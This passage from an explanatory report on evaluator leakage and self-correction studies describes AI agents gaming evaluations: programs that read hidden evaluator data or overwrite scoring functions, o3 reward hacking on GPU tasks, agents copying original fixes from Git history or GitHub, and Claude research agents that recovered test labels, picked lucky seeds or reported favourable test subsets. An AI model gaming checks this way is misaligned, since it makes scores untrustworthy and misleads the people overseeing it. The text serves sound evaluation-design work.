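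Even when these conditions hold, the result is an upper limit, and the actual error may be far smaller. The union bound adds the candidates' chances of failure as though no two could fail on the same sample. It also counts every transcript in full, including those that would almost never occur and those that lead to the same candidate. And it allows for a generator that uses every bit to fit the test items, whereas most searches use the scores to find candidates that really are better.

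Some generators come close to the limit. With 10,000 random labels, a generator could divide the items into 50 blocks of 200, switch its predictions to "yes" one block at a time, and learn from a one-bit answer whether each switch raised the score. By keeping the changes that helped, it would gain about 2.8 points on average, against a limit of 4.4 for 50 one-bit answers. An error of two or three points is therefore a practical concern for an experimenter who returns 50 such answers.

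A more careful count can lower the limit. *What Fits* considers a search with 5,000 test items and up to 50 queries, in which each answer states only whether the candidate beat the best so far. Counting all 2^50 sequences of answers gives a limit of 6.2 points. But a candidate that was the seventh to set a new best depends only on when the earlier improvements occurred, which leaves only about 14 million possibilities. The limit for this candidate is 4.7 points, including an allowance for checking all seven improvements. When accuracy is far from 50%, a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's can reduce the limit further, by up to half.

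### Applying the count to a prediction claim

Dwork and colleagues' version of the argument applies to more than accuracy. If a misleading result has probability at most β for any choice fixed in advance, it has probability at most |M|·β for a choice that depends on which of |M| possible transcripts occurred. This bound can sometimes support a prediction claim even after a small leak.

Suppose the generator nominates ten programs from the pool of postage programs, where 10% would pass, and all ten pass. An unskilled generator would do this about once in ten billion trials. If the generator had received ten pass-or-fail answers before making its nominations, there would be 1,024 possible transcripts, which raises the probability for an unskilled generator by at most a factor of 1,024, to about one in ten million. If those answers were all that leaked, the nominations are still strong evidence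 of skill. With fifty answers, the same calculation gives a limit above 1, so it can't rule out an unskilled generator.

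## By what routes do outcomes reach the generator?

The limit based on transcript length holds only if the experimenter counts everything that reaches the generator, and scores are often a small part of that. The table lists six carriers of information about outcomes, with an example of each from the postage experiment.

| What carries the information | Example |
|---|---|
| A scoring call | The generator submits a program and learns whether it passed |
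| Error messages and printed output | The evaluator returns a message with the correct price of a parcel that the program got wrong |
| A process or file system shared with the evaluator | The submitted program opens the list of correct prices during the test |
| State kept between runs | A database still holds last week's programs and their results |
| Files derived from outcomes | The task instructions include a price copied from the hidden list |
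| People who have seen results | The experimenter reads which parcels caused failures and rewrites the generator's prompt |

Experimenters usually set up the scoring call on purpose and can count its uses. The other routes often exist by accident, and a single use of one can reveal much more than a score does. On a test with 10,000 yes-or-no items and a 5% risk of error, one score to three decimals gives a limit of 2.3 points. If the reply also contains 1,000 characters of printed text, the same formula gives a limit of 48 points. A program with access to the labels could encode more than 6,500 of them in that much text.

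### Two leaks in a load-balancing task

Some large language models consist of many parts, called experts, that run on several chips, and a chip with too many busy experts makes the others wait. In EPLB (expert-parallelism load balancer), the AgentDiscover task mentioned earlier, a candidate decides where to place the load, and the evaluator scores the placement on the next recorded workload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the agent obtained this hidden workload in two ways.

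One route was the file system. The agent wrote its programs in a sandbox that blocked access to the recordings, but the evaluator ran the submitted programs outside that sandbox, where they could read the recordings. Programs that did so raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44.

The barrier kept the agent from seeing the recording, but the submitted program could still read the evaluator's data. The agent could therefore write a program that would look up the recording later. Such a program is written before the evaluation starts, but its placement, which is the prediction the task is meant to test, is not determined until the program runs.

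A keyword blocklist, which rejects programs that contain certain words, did not stop this leak. A program can build a file path while it runs, so the forbidden words need not appear in its text, and even a longer list would miss some ways of writing the same operation. Farahbakhsh and colleagues instead replaced the private data with an empty directory, which works however the program is written because the program can no longer open the data.

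The other way was through printed output. The evaluator sent the agent whatever a candidate printed, which is normally useful for finding bugs. It also replayed the same workloads in the same order at every evaluation. Candidates printed the workloads they received as input, and later candidates contained ready-made answers for them. In the strongest run the score rose to 0.201, from a best honest score of 0.153. (The two leaks have different starting scores, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable.)

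The evaluator scores each placement on the next workload, so these programs received each step's hidden data as input at the next step, without having to open a forbidden file. The barrier between the evaluation and the agent's feedback failed. The leak depended on both the programs printing their inputs and the evaluator replaying the same workloads. New workloads each time would have made the stored answers out of date, and without the printed output the agent would have had to learn about the fixed sequence from scores, which is much slower. A keyword list could not have helped, because printing an input is ordinary practice and a stored answer looks like any other constant in a program.

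### Learning the outcome and altering the score

Other evaluators in the same study gave high scores to programs that had learned no hidden information. In the LLM-SQL task, the candidate program reorders the rows of a table so that a language model can reuse its work when consecutive rows begin the same way. The evaluator did not check that the returned table contained the original rows. A candidate that returned a table repeating one long row scored 0.994, while the best valid reordering scored 0.737.

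In the signal-cleaning task, the candidate ran in the same process as the code that calculated its score. One candidate replaced the evaluator's correlation function with one that always returned a billion, and scored 200 million. Another printed a score of a billion and exited, and the evaluator reported that number as the result.

| What the program did | Did it need hidden data? | Did the evaluator's own code produce the score? | Repair |
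|---|---|---|---|
| Read the future workload | Yes | Yes | Keep the data out of the program's reach |
| Returned one row repeatedly | No | Yes, with a check missing | Compare the output with the input |
| Replaced the correlation function | No | No | Calculate the score in a separate process |

If a program altered its score, an experimenter can recover the correct score by running the program again with a protected evaluator. If the program instead contains leaked answers, the protected evaluator will give the same high score on the same data, because the answers are correct. The experimenter then needs new data to show that the program cannot predict.

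A program that shares a process with its scorer can both obtain the outcome and alter the score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an organisation that tests AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer had already calculated the correct answer when it ran the program, which found that answer in memory and returned it. The program also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, which altered the measured speed. In another case, o3 changed the meaning of "equal" so that every comparison with the correct answer succeeded, which altered the score without the program needing the answer.

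METR found such behaviour more than 43 times as often in RE-Bench tasks as in HCAST tasks. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different. Scoring code can reveal where the evaluator keeps its answers and which parts of the evaluator a program could change, even though the code is not itself an outcome.

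An attempt to find answers does not prove that any leaked. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the solutions, but the environment did not contain any, so no information about outcomes reached the model. METR still counted this as reward hacking, its term for cheating to get a high score.

### Version history that contained the fix

Many benchmarks for coding agents use real bugs from public software projects. The agent receives the project as it was before someone fixed the bug and has to write its own fix. The evaluator then runs hidden tests taken from the original fix. The projects use Git, which stores the text of every saved change (a *commit*). If the agent's copy includes commits from after the starting point, it may contain the original fix, which the agent can copy to pass the tests.

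*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 such tasks. It compared the public test environments, which still contained later commits, with copies that had the same working files but no later history. The table shows the share of tasks that five of the models solved.

| Model | With later history | Without it | Change (points) |
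|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |

The figures with later history have a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, so the small changes may be due to chance, but the large ones change the ranking. Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.5 by 2.9 points with the later history but trailed by 3.1 points without it. Qwen3-Coder Next fell from first to last among the four Qwen models in the study.

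The models had the same access but differed in how often they looked at the history during ordinary work. Gupta and colleagues also told the Qwen models to consult the history before editing any file. Qwen3.6 27B then solved 66.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.4% under the normal instructions and 49.7% without the later history. The leak may not account for all of the 17-point difference between the highest and lowest figures, because the instruction also changed and older commits can legitimately help. But the result shows that changing the prompt can turn a small leak into a large one.

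Gupta and colleagues also counted the successful runs in which the agent had displayed the exact commit with the original fix. For GPT-5.4, these made up 5.3% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 3.3 points without the history, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks on its own. For Opus 4.6, they made up 4.7%, less than its drop of 6.9 points. The count leaves out fixes that an agent saw in other ways, such as in a later commit containing the same change.

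A partial clean-up can leave the same leak in other projects. *SWE-bench-Multilingual*, a related benchmark, used code that removed later history from Python projects but not from those in other languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports results for eight models on its 300 tasks before and after a full clean-up. No model scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller drops, such as 2.0 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, are less certain.

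The problem also affects tests in which agents repair security flaws. In a case from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), the description suggested that an earlier change had reintroduced an old fault. Before editing any code, the agent searched the commit history for the original report's number and found a commit with the exact change it needed. A careful programmer would also look up the old report, so this kind of leak does not require an intention to cheat.

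Some experimenters forbid commands that display the Git history instead of removing the history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans two such commands. If an agent's software cannot block them, a successful run that used either one counts as a failure. This ban has the same weakness as the keyword list in EPLB, since other commands can show the same changes. It can also penalise an agent that read only older, legitimate history.

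### Copies outside the test environment

Even if the agent's copy of a project has been cleaned, the agent may be able to download another that has not. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the same benchmark, reports that one leading model copied the original fix word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub in 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. It might have failed some of the other 114 in a second run even with GitHub available, but its original successes did not show that it could solve all 351 by itself.

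Earlier tests found far fewer cases. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, searched its records of agents working on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same type. Across 498 tasks, it found two successes in which o3 had read a newer version of the software, and none for the other models it checked. In a set of security puzzles called Cybench, o3 and GPT-5 found secret answer strings in solutions published online. According to Hamin and Edelman, at least 0.3% of Cybench records contain a success of this kind. A low rate for one model and benchmark is therefore weak evidence about another.

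Blocking the network can expose a different fault, in which agents change what the evaluator tests without learning anything about the hidden tests. Dan and colleagues found that some agents that could not download a software library made a fake one. The agents put it outside the files they submitted, but the evaluator used it because it ran in the same sandbox. The submissions passed there and failed in a clean copy of the environment.

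### Instructions and settings written from the answers

A file can reveal outcomes even if it contains no scores. In SWE-Bench Pro, the people who wrote the task instructions could see the original fixes and hidden tests. Dan and colleagues identified 22 tasks whose main defect was that the instructions revealed part of the solution. Some instructions went through the original fix file by file, and others contained expected values copied from the tests. One set of instructions specified which block of code to change in a particular function. The revised version describes only how the program should behave when an error occurs.

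To separate specifications from leaks, the engineers who revised the benchmark followed the rule that instructions must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the original fix produces it. This rule can be hard to apply. Reviewers dismissed the suspected defect in 45 tasks, including 26 where the instructions had been suspected of leaking the solution. Too little detail is also a defect, because a correct program can then fail a test for an unstated requirement.

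Settings files can have the same problem. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file that they could open but that was not meant for them. In Gallego's experiment, the task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out settings. In all these cases, a log of scoring calls would look normal because the agent received the information before making any.

### What survives a restart

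Restarting a generator may not produce an independent trial, because a restart clears the model's conversation but can leave information elsewhere. Akhbari distinguishes the state that agents share during a run, the outside environment they act on, such as a code repository, and the state that carries over from one run to the next. Of these, only the shared state disappears when the run ends.

AgentDiscover regularly replaces its agent with a new one that has an empty conversation, but the new agent can consult a database of every earlier program, its score and the lessons that previous agents recorded. It also inherits a folder of tools and notes. The experimenter must therefore count the queries from every session towards a search claim, and cannot assume that a new session is free of earlier outcomes when making a prediction claim.

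Notes about earlier results can be useful even to an agent that already has the scores. In AgentDiscover, a second agent can read the records of finished sessions and write advice for later ones. It sees the scores but has no access to the evaluator or the candidate programs. Farahbakhsh and colleagues copied unfinished searches at 15 points and added this advice to one copy of each. The next agent beat the previous best score within two attempts in 73% of cases with the advice and 33% without it. A stronger model wrote the advice, so part of the gain may come from better general guidance rather than information about outcomes. Deleting the scores but keeping the notes would still pass on something learned from the scores.

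### People and programs that adjust the generator

Outcomes also reach the generator when a person reads the results and changes the generator's prompt, its settings or the threshold for accepting a candidate. The generator's transcript may contain no queries, since the person made them. If the experimenter tries 16 prompts and keeps the one with the best score, the choice carries at most four bits about the test data. A new prompt written after reading the failed items can carry far more, because it can describe what those items have in common. Even a target score passes on a result. AgentDiscover gives its agent a number to beat and tells it to change its approach if progress levels off below that number.

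A program can take over this role from the researcher. *Claw-SWE-Bench* compares several harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and carries out its commands. One came from Meta-Harness, a method that repeatedly rewrites a harness using its results on a set of tasks. The rewriting and the final test used the same 350 tasks. The rewritten harness solved more of these tasks than the original with each of three language models, by 2.8, 6.6 and 3.4 percentage points.

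*Claw-SWE-Bench* warns that this is not a fair comparison with the other harnesses, which had no such feedback. Agreement across three models does not resolve this problem, because all three used a harness fitted to the same tasks. The language models may have received no outcomes during the final test, but the generator in this experiment is the model together with its harness, and the harness had already been run on the test many times.

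## Did language models correct their own mistakes, or did the answer key tell them when to stop?

In several early studies of self-correction, the software around the language model compared each answer with the answer key during the test and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. Accuracy rose, which looked like evidence that models could find and fix their own mistakes. When other researchers repeated the procedure without the key, accuracy usually fell.

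In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and writes a new one. Researchers call this *intrinsic* self-correction when the model gets no outside information. It involves a kind of prediction claim, because the model must judge which of its answers are wrong before it receives any outcomes. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, asked a model to find problems with its answer and then improve it. They allowed up to two rounds and stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one.

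### How a stopping rule raises the score

Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. Each time it revises its answers, it changes a fifth of the right ones to wrong and a fifth of the wrong ones to right, so it is no more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

| | First answers right | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 75 | 65 | 59 |
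| With the key | 75 | 80 | 84 |

Without the answer key, the model revises all 100 answers. In the first round, it makes 15 of the 75 right answers wrong and corrects 5 of the 25 wrong ones, leaving 65 right. In the second, it makes 13 right answers wrong and corrects 7 wrong ones. With the key, the software sends back only the wrong answers, so the model can't make a right answer wrong. It corrects 5 of the 25 wrong answers in the first round and 4 of the remaining 20 in the second.

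Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula. If a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers repaired and h the share of right answers spoiled, one round changes accuracy by

(1 − a)·r − a·h.

Suppose a model answers a fraction a of questions correctly on its first try, and revision then corrects a fraction r of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction h of its right ones. If the answer key is used to stop revision once an answer is right, h is zero and accuracy can't fall. Without the key, revision raises accuracy only if r is more than a/(1 − a) times h. That means more than three times h for a model that starts at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times h for one that starts at 95%.

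### The same models with and without the key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran this comparison on benchmarks where earlier studies had reported gains. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and CommonSenseQA multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, but the models answered them from memory. Each model gave an answer, reviewed it and answered again, for at most two rounds. The process stopped at the first correct answer when the answer key was used, whereas without the key the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

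| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the key | Without it, one round | Without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
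| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | not run | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | not run | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0% | not run | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | not run | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Accuracy rose above that of the first answers in every result with the key and in none without it. Some of the differences are small. On HotpotQA, which had only 100 questions, GPT-3.5 gained three correct answers with the key and lost one without it. Models other than GPT-3.5 were tested on 200 questions from each of the other two benchmarks. But chance cannot explain GPT-3.5's fall of 38 points on CommonSenseQA, which used 1,221 questions.

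Random guessing would produce most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. If a program used the key to find the wrong answers and replaced each with a random option it had not yet tried, two rounds would correct half of them. Accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached.

The size of the losses depends partly on the wording of the review prompt. Telling a model to find problems implies that there are some, and CommonSenseQA has many plausible wrong options it could switch to. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts with GPT-4-Turbo, and none improved its accuracy. When they asked it to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy after two rounds was only half a percentage point below that of its first answers on each benchmark, or one question in 200.

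Kim and colleagues had disclosed that they used the answer key and had published a similar comparison in an appendix, but their main results table contained only the figures obtained with the key. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved on all eight of their benchmarks, for example from 77.95% to 85.43% on GSM8K. Without it, accuracy fell on seven of the eight, including from 77.95% to 72.83% on GSM8K and from 64.56% to 46.06% on CommonSenseQA.

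In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent learned whether each of its answers to a HotpotQA question matched the answer key. After each wrong answer, it wrote a note about what might have gone wrong and tried again. When GPT-4 was also given the relevant passages, its accuracy on 100 questions rose from 68% to 80% over these retries. Shinn and colleagues describe this as correction without access to the true answer, but only the answer's text was hidden from the agent. The notes seem to have helped, because agents that retried without them solved none of the questions they had first failed. The experiment does not show that the agent could have identified its failures without the key.

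### When a check is available in real use

Programmers often have tests that a program must pass, and a model can legitimately use the results too. Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback where it exists. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback. They classify studies that use the correct answers as unrealistic, because real applications do not have those answers. Huang and colleagues add that anyone who already had the answers would have little reason to ask a model.

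The result is valid where the same kind of check will be available. *Learning to Correct* (2026) makes the check an explicit part of the task. A model gets up to K attempts at a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training rewards the model if any attempt succeeds. A high success rate then supports a claim about search with K checker queries per problem, but not about how often the model would be right if nobody checked its answers.

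A model can also write its own tests, which requires no hidden data. When Shinn and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, its success rate rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. The self-written tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On 50 hard tasks in Rust, the full method raised the success rate from 60% to 68%, while revising without tests lowered it to 52%. Each Rust change amounts to only four tasks, but together they suggest that GPT-4 needed the tests to avoid changing programs that were already correct.

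### One bit per question

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much it helps to tell a model only whether its answer was right. The test used 709 multiple-choice questions from MalAlgoQA. In each, the model sees an answer to a mathematics problem and picks which of four lines of reasoning led to it. In one condition, the model reviewed its choice without help. In the other, the prompt first stated whether the choice was correct. The table shows averages over ten runs.

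| Model | First answer | Gain from the bit, compared with unaided review | Wrong answers repaired with the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 75.0% | 3.5 points | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 5.9 points | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 6.5 points | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 7.4 points | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 1.1 points | 41.3% |

Much of the gain came from keeping right answers. The models kept between 97% and 99.9% of the choices that the prompt confirmed, but they were much less successful at correcting wrong ones. After a rejected choice, guessing among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time, and only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 clearly did better. Mistral-Large reached 77.6% with the bit, but it would have reached 83.3% if it had kept every confirmed choice and guessed among the other three on the rest.

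The model receives only one bit per question, but on a yes-or-no test those bits are enough to reveal the whole answer key. The limit based on transcript length therefore gives no useful protection.

However, the models could recognize some of their errors. When they reviewed their answers without help, they were about 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong choice as a right one. Accuracy hardly changed because right choices were far more common to begin with, and the models often replaced one wrong choice with another.

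### Training for self-correction

Developers can use an answer key to train a model to correct itself without showing it the key during the test. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this with Google's Gemini models in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on its first attempt at MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 41.4% on its second. It changed 4.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

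When trained to imitate successful corrections, the model either kept changing right answers to wrong ones or learned to change almost nothing, depending on the examples. Kumar and colleagues instead trained it on its own attempts, which a checker marked. They first trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. They then rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. On MATH, the original model lost 11.2 points between attempts, while the trained model gained about 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. The model received no feedback from the checker during the test, so this is evidence of intrinsic self-correction.

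Some models also correct themselves before they finish their first answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in models' partly written solutions and let the models continue. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 89.3% on GSM8K with the planted errors and 96.4% without them. Command R7B, a much smaller model, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own, but the result suggests one reason a separate review may add little for a reasoning model.

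### What newer models gain from a second look

The effect of unaided revision now depends heavily on the task. Tao and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 on MalAlgoQA, and their scores fell by 0.4 and 1.1 points after they reviewed their answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains on SAT problems, where the solver must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Without a key, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Across five models, revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the SAT problems. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, Haiku corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

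These results count against Tao and colleagues' general explanation that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about an answer without external information. A SAT formula contains everything needed to check a proposed solution, and checking is far easier than finding one, so a second look can help by giving the model more time to calculate. Tao and colleagues also write that review never gave a significant improvement over answering again, but their own results show a small but significant one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events, from 53.0% to 54.8%.

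Stav and colleagues compared the revised answers with a single first answer, so their gains do not show that revision is the best use of the extra computation. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that, with nine GPT-3.5 responses each, a debate between copies of the model scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a majority vote scored 88.2%. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models up to five rounds of revision and found that accuracy mostly levelled off after the first or second.

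Zhang's study of 29 openly available models found mixed results. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. The largest gains were above 25 points. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers but made 44 of its originally correct answers wrong (19%).

Zhang also tested a possible substitute for the key, a small program that uses signals such as the model's confidence to decide whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those the program selected raised it to 86.0%. The program learns from correct answers, so it needs a separate test set. Zhang could not confirm that all the recorded results had one and calls the results exploratory.

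## What happened when automated researchers could query the test set without limit?

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which language-model agents decided when to query the evaluator and how to use its answers. In the self-correction studies, the software consulted the answer key according to a fixed rule. The agents reached a near-perfect score on a research problem in five days, partly by methods that exploited the scores.

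### A strong model with a weak teacher

The problem is how to train a capable model when the only labels come from a less capable one. People would face the same difficulty on a larger scale when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times as large. In the main task, a model had to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher labelled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the student learned from those labels.

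The measure of success was performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a research group, writes as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance and "ceiling" is the student's performance when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that copies all the teacher's mistakes gets 0, and one that does worse than the teacher gets a negative value.

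Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. They then started nine agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each a different research direction. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, trained students and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

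Wen and colleagues removed the training and test labels from the agents' sandboxes. An agent could send its predictions for the test items to a remote service, which returned the PGR, and could do this any number of times. Because the agents shared their findings, a score sent to one could also influence the other eight, so the relevant transcript is the whole team's.

### What the agents did with the scores

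One way to exploit the scores was to choose favourable random seeds. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The best seed's score is partly luck, as in Roth's experiment. The luck can accumulate over several generations, because a student trained on the best model's outputs may repeat guesses that happened to be right on the test items. Some of the gain may be real, since seeds can produce models of different quality.

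Agents also inferred labels directly. They found the five test items where their predictions were least certain and recovered those labels by changing one prediction at a time, which takes six submissions.

Learning five labels could explain only a small part of the headline PGR of 0.97. Suppose the test has 1,000 items, performance means accuracy, and the ceiling is 10 points above the teacher. An agent that guessed on the five items would get about half of them right, so learning all five labels would raise its accuracy by about 0.25 points and its PGR by about 0.025. But the agent could have continued with more items, and we don't know how much seed selection contributed to the result.

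Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited scoring, "our test set is a validation set", meaning a set used to choose between candidates. The 0.97 therefore probably overestimates the winning method's performance on new chat data.

Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions suppressed these exploits only when it was very tight, at roughly ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits. This is plausible because recovering the labels took six submissions, which is more than half of a cap of ten but a small share of a cap of 100. The figure of ten is a rough guide for this task, since the study does not compare final scores under different caps.

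### Shortcuts that needed no scores

The researchers also prepared a mathematics task and a coding task, in which the student judged whether a proposed solution was correct. Agents found ways to do well on both without learning from the weak teacher. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups contained more correct solutions. The teacher's labels could have been enough to identify the better groups. Agents also wrote tests for the code they were supposed to judge, ran the code on them and used the results to decide whether it was correct.

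The experiment was meant to represent problems that can't be checked by running code, so running the code counted as a shortcut, though it is normally a sensible check. These exploits are gaming rather than evaluator leakage, and hiding the scores or capping submissions would not have prevented them.

A test on data from another source would not have exposed methods that relied on dataset patterns either. Each task's test set included harder examples or examples from different collections, and these methods did well on those too, because the patterns were still present. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which had proved more resistant to shortcuts. They had not predicted any of the exploits, including those that did not use scores, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment.

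Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries. Its examples are choosing the most common answer and running the code, both of which a reviewer can recognise in a submitted program. A lucky seed is harder to spot because the winning program may differ from the losing ones only in the seed. The disqualifications therefore give less assurance about seed selection than about the shortcuts.

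Agents behaved similarly in a pilot for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which had weaker safeguards. They worked directly in the code repositories of published scientific benchmarks and reported their own final scores. Severe evaluation gaming occurred in 5 of the 12 tasks. It included reporting results on only a favourable part of the test set and using information from the test set to choose models. The paper notes that this need not be intentional, since many repositories lack fixed data splits or a clear definition of the score.

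### What the transfer tests support

To test whether the methods worked beyond the chat data, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to the mathematics and coding tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it still scored about double the human-tuned methods. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on what the student could do before training, and the student was much weaker at code.

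The mathematics result is strong evidence that the search found a useful method. Lucky seeds and stolen labels on the chat test cannot explain a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics, because they contain no information about which mathematical solutions are correct. However, if the researchers chose the settings based on scores on the new test sets, the transfer figures also partly reflect that selection. The tests also used the same pair of models as the search, so they do not show whether the methods would work with other models.

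A trial in Anthropic's production training system was less successful. The researchers used one of the methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on data about which replies people found helpful. The best configuration raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78 in the search, so the trial is no evidence for or against the 0.97 method at production scale. The tested method estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is and replaces the labels with probabilities. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to a weak signal from the base model about which reply was better. They suspect that a better way of eliciting the model's preferences would help, but had not tried one.

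With unlimited access to scores and 800 agent-hours, this team found a method that reached 0.97 on the chat test. Its best method also beat the human-tuned ones on two other tasks with the same models. It is less clear how reliably such a search succeeds, because a second team of nine agents, with no assigned directions, reached only about three times the human result.

The results do not show that agents search better than people on an equal budget. The agents spent 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have spent 112, and the people only tuned existing methods. A fair comparison would also need the number of submissions on each side, but the headline budget is in hours and dollars.

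### Why success in the search is not foresight

None of these results measures whether the agents could predict which methods would work before seeing scores. The transfer tests most resemble such a measurement, because the methods were fixed before they were tested on the new data. But the researchers selected those methods after seeing the chat scores, so the selection did not rely on any forecast by the agents.

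While developing the system, Wen and colleagues tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. Progress was much worse than when the agents received a vague direction and devised ideas as they went. Many ideas that had sounded principled did not work, and the pool concentrated on a few approaches. The finding is preliminary and does not separate these two causes, but it suggests that results received during the search mattered a great deal.

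Consistent with this, Anthropic suggests in its summary that many cheap experiments might compensate for a poor sense of which ideas are promising. That would make the agents useful for research even if they were bad at prediction.

### How the August follow-up separated search from testing

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study with stricter separation. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small models, such as deception and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. The study used four sources of results.

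| Source | Who received the results | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per behaviour | The agents, after each attempt | Search |
| Three tests of general ability | The agents, as pass or fail | Rejecting methods that damaged the model |
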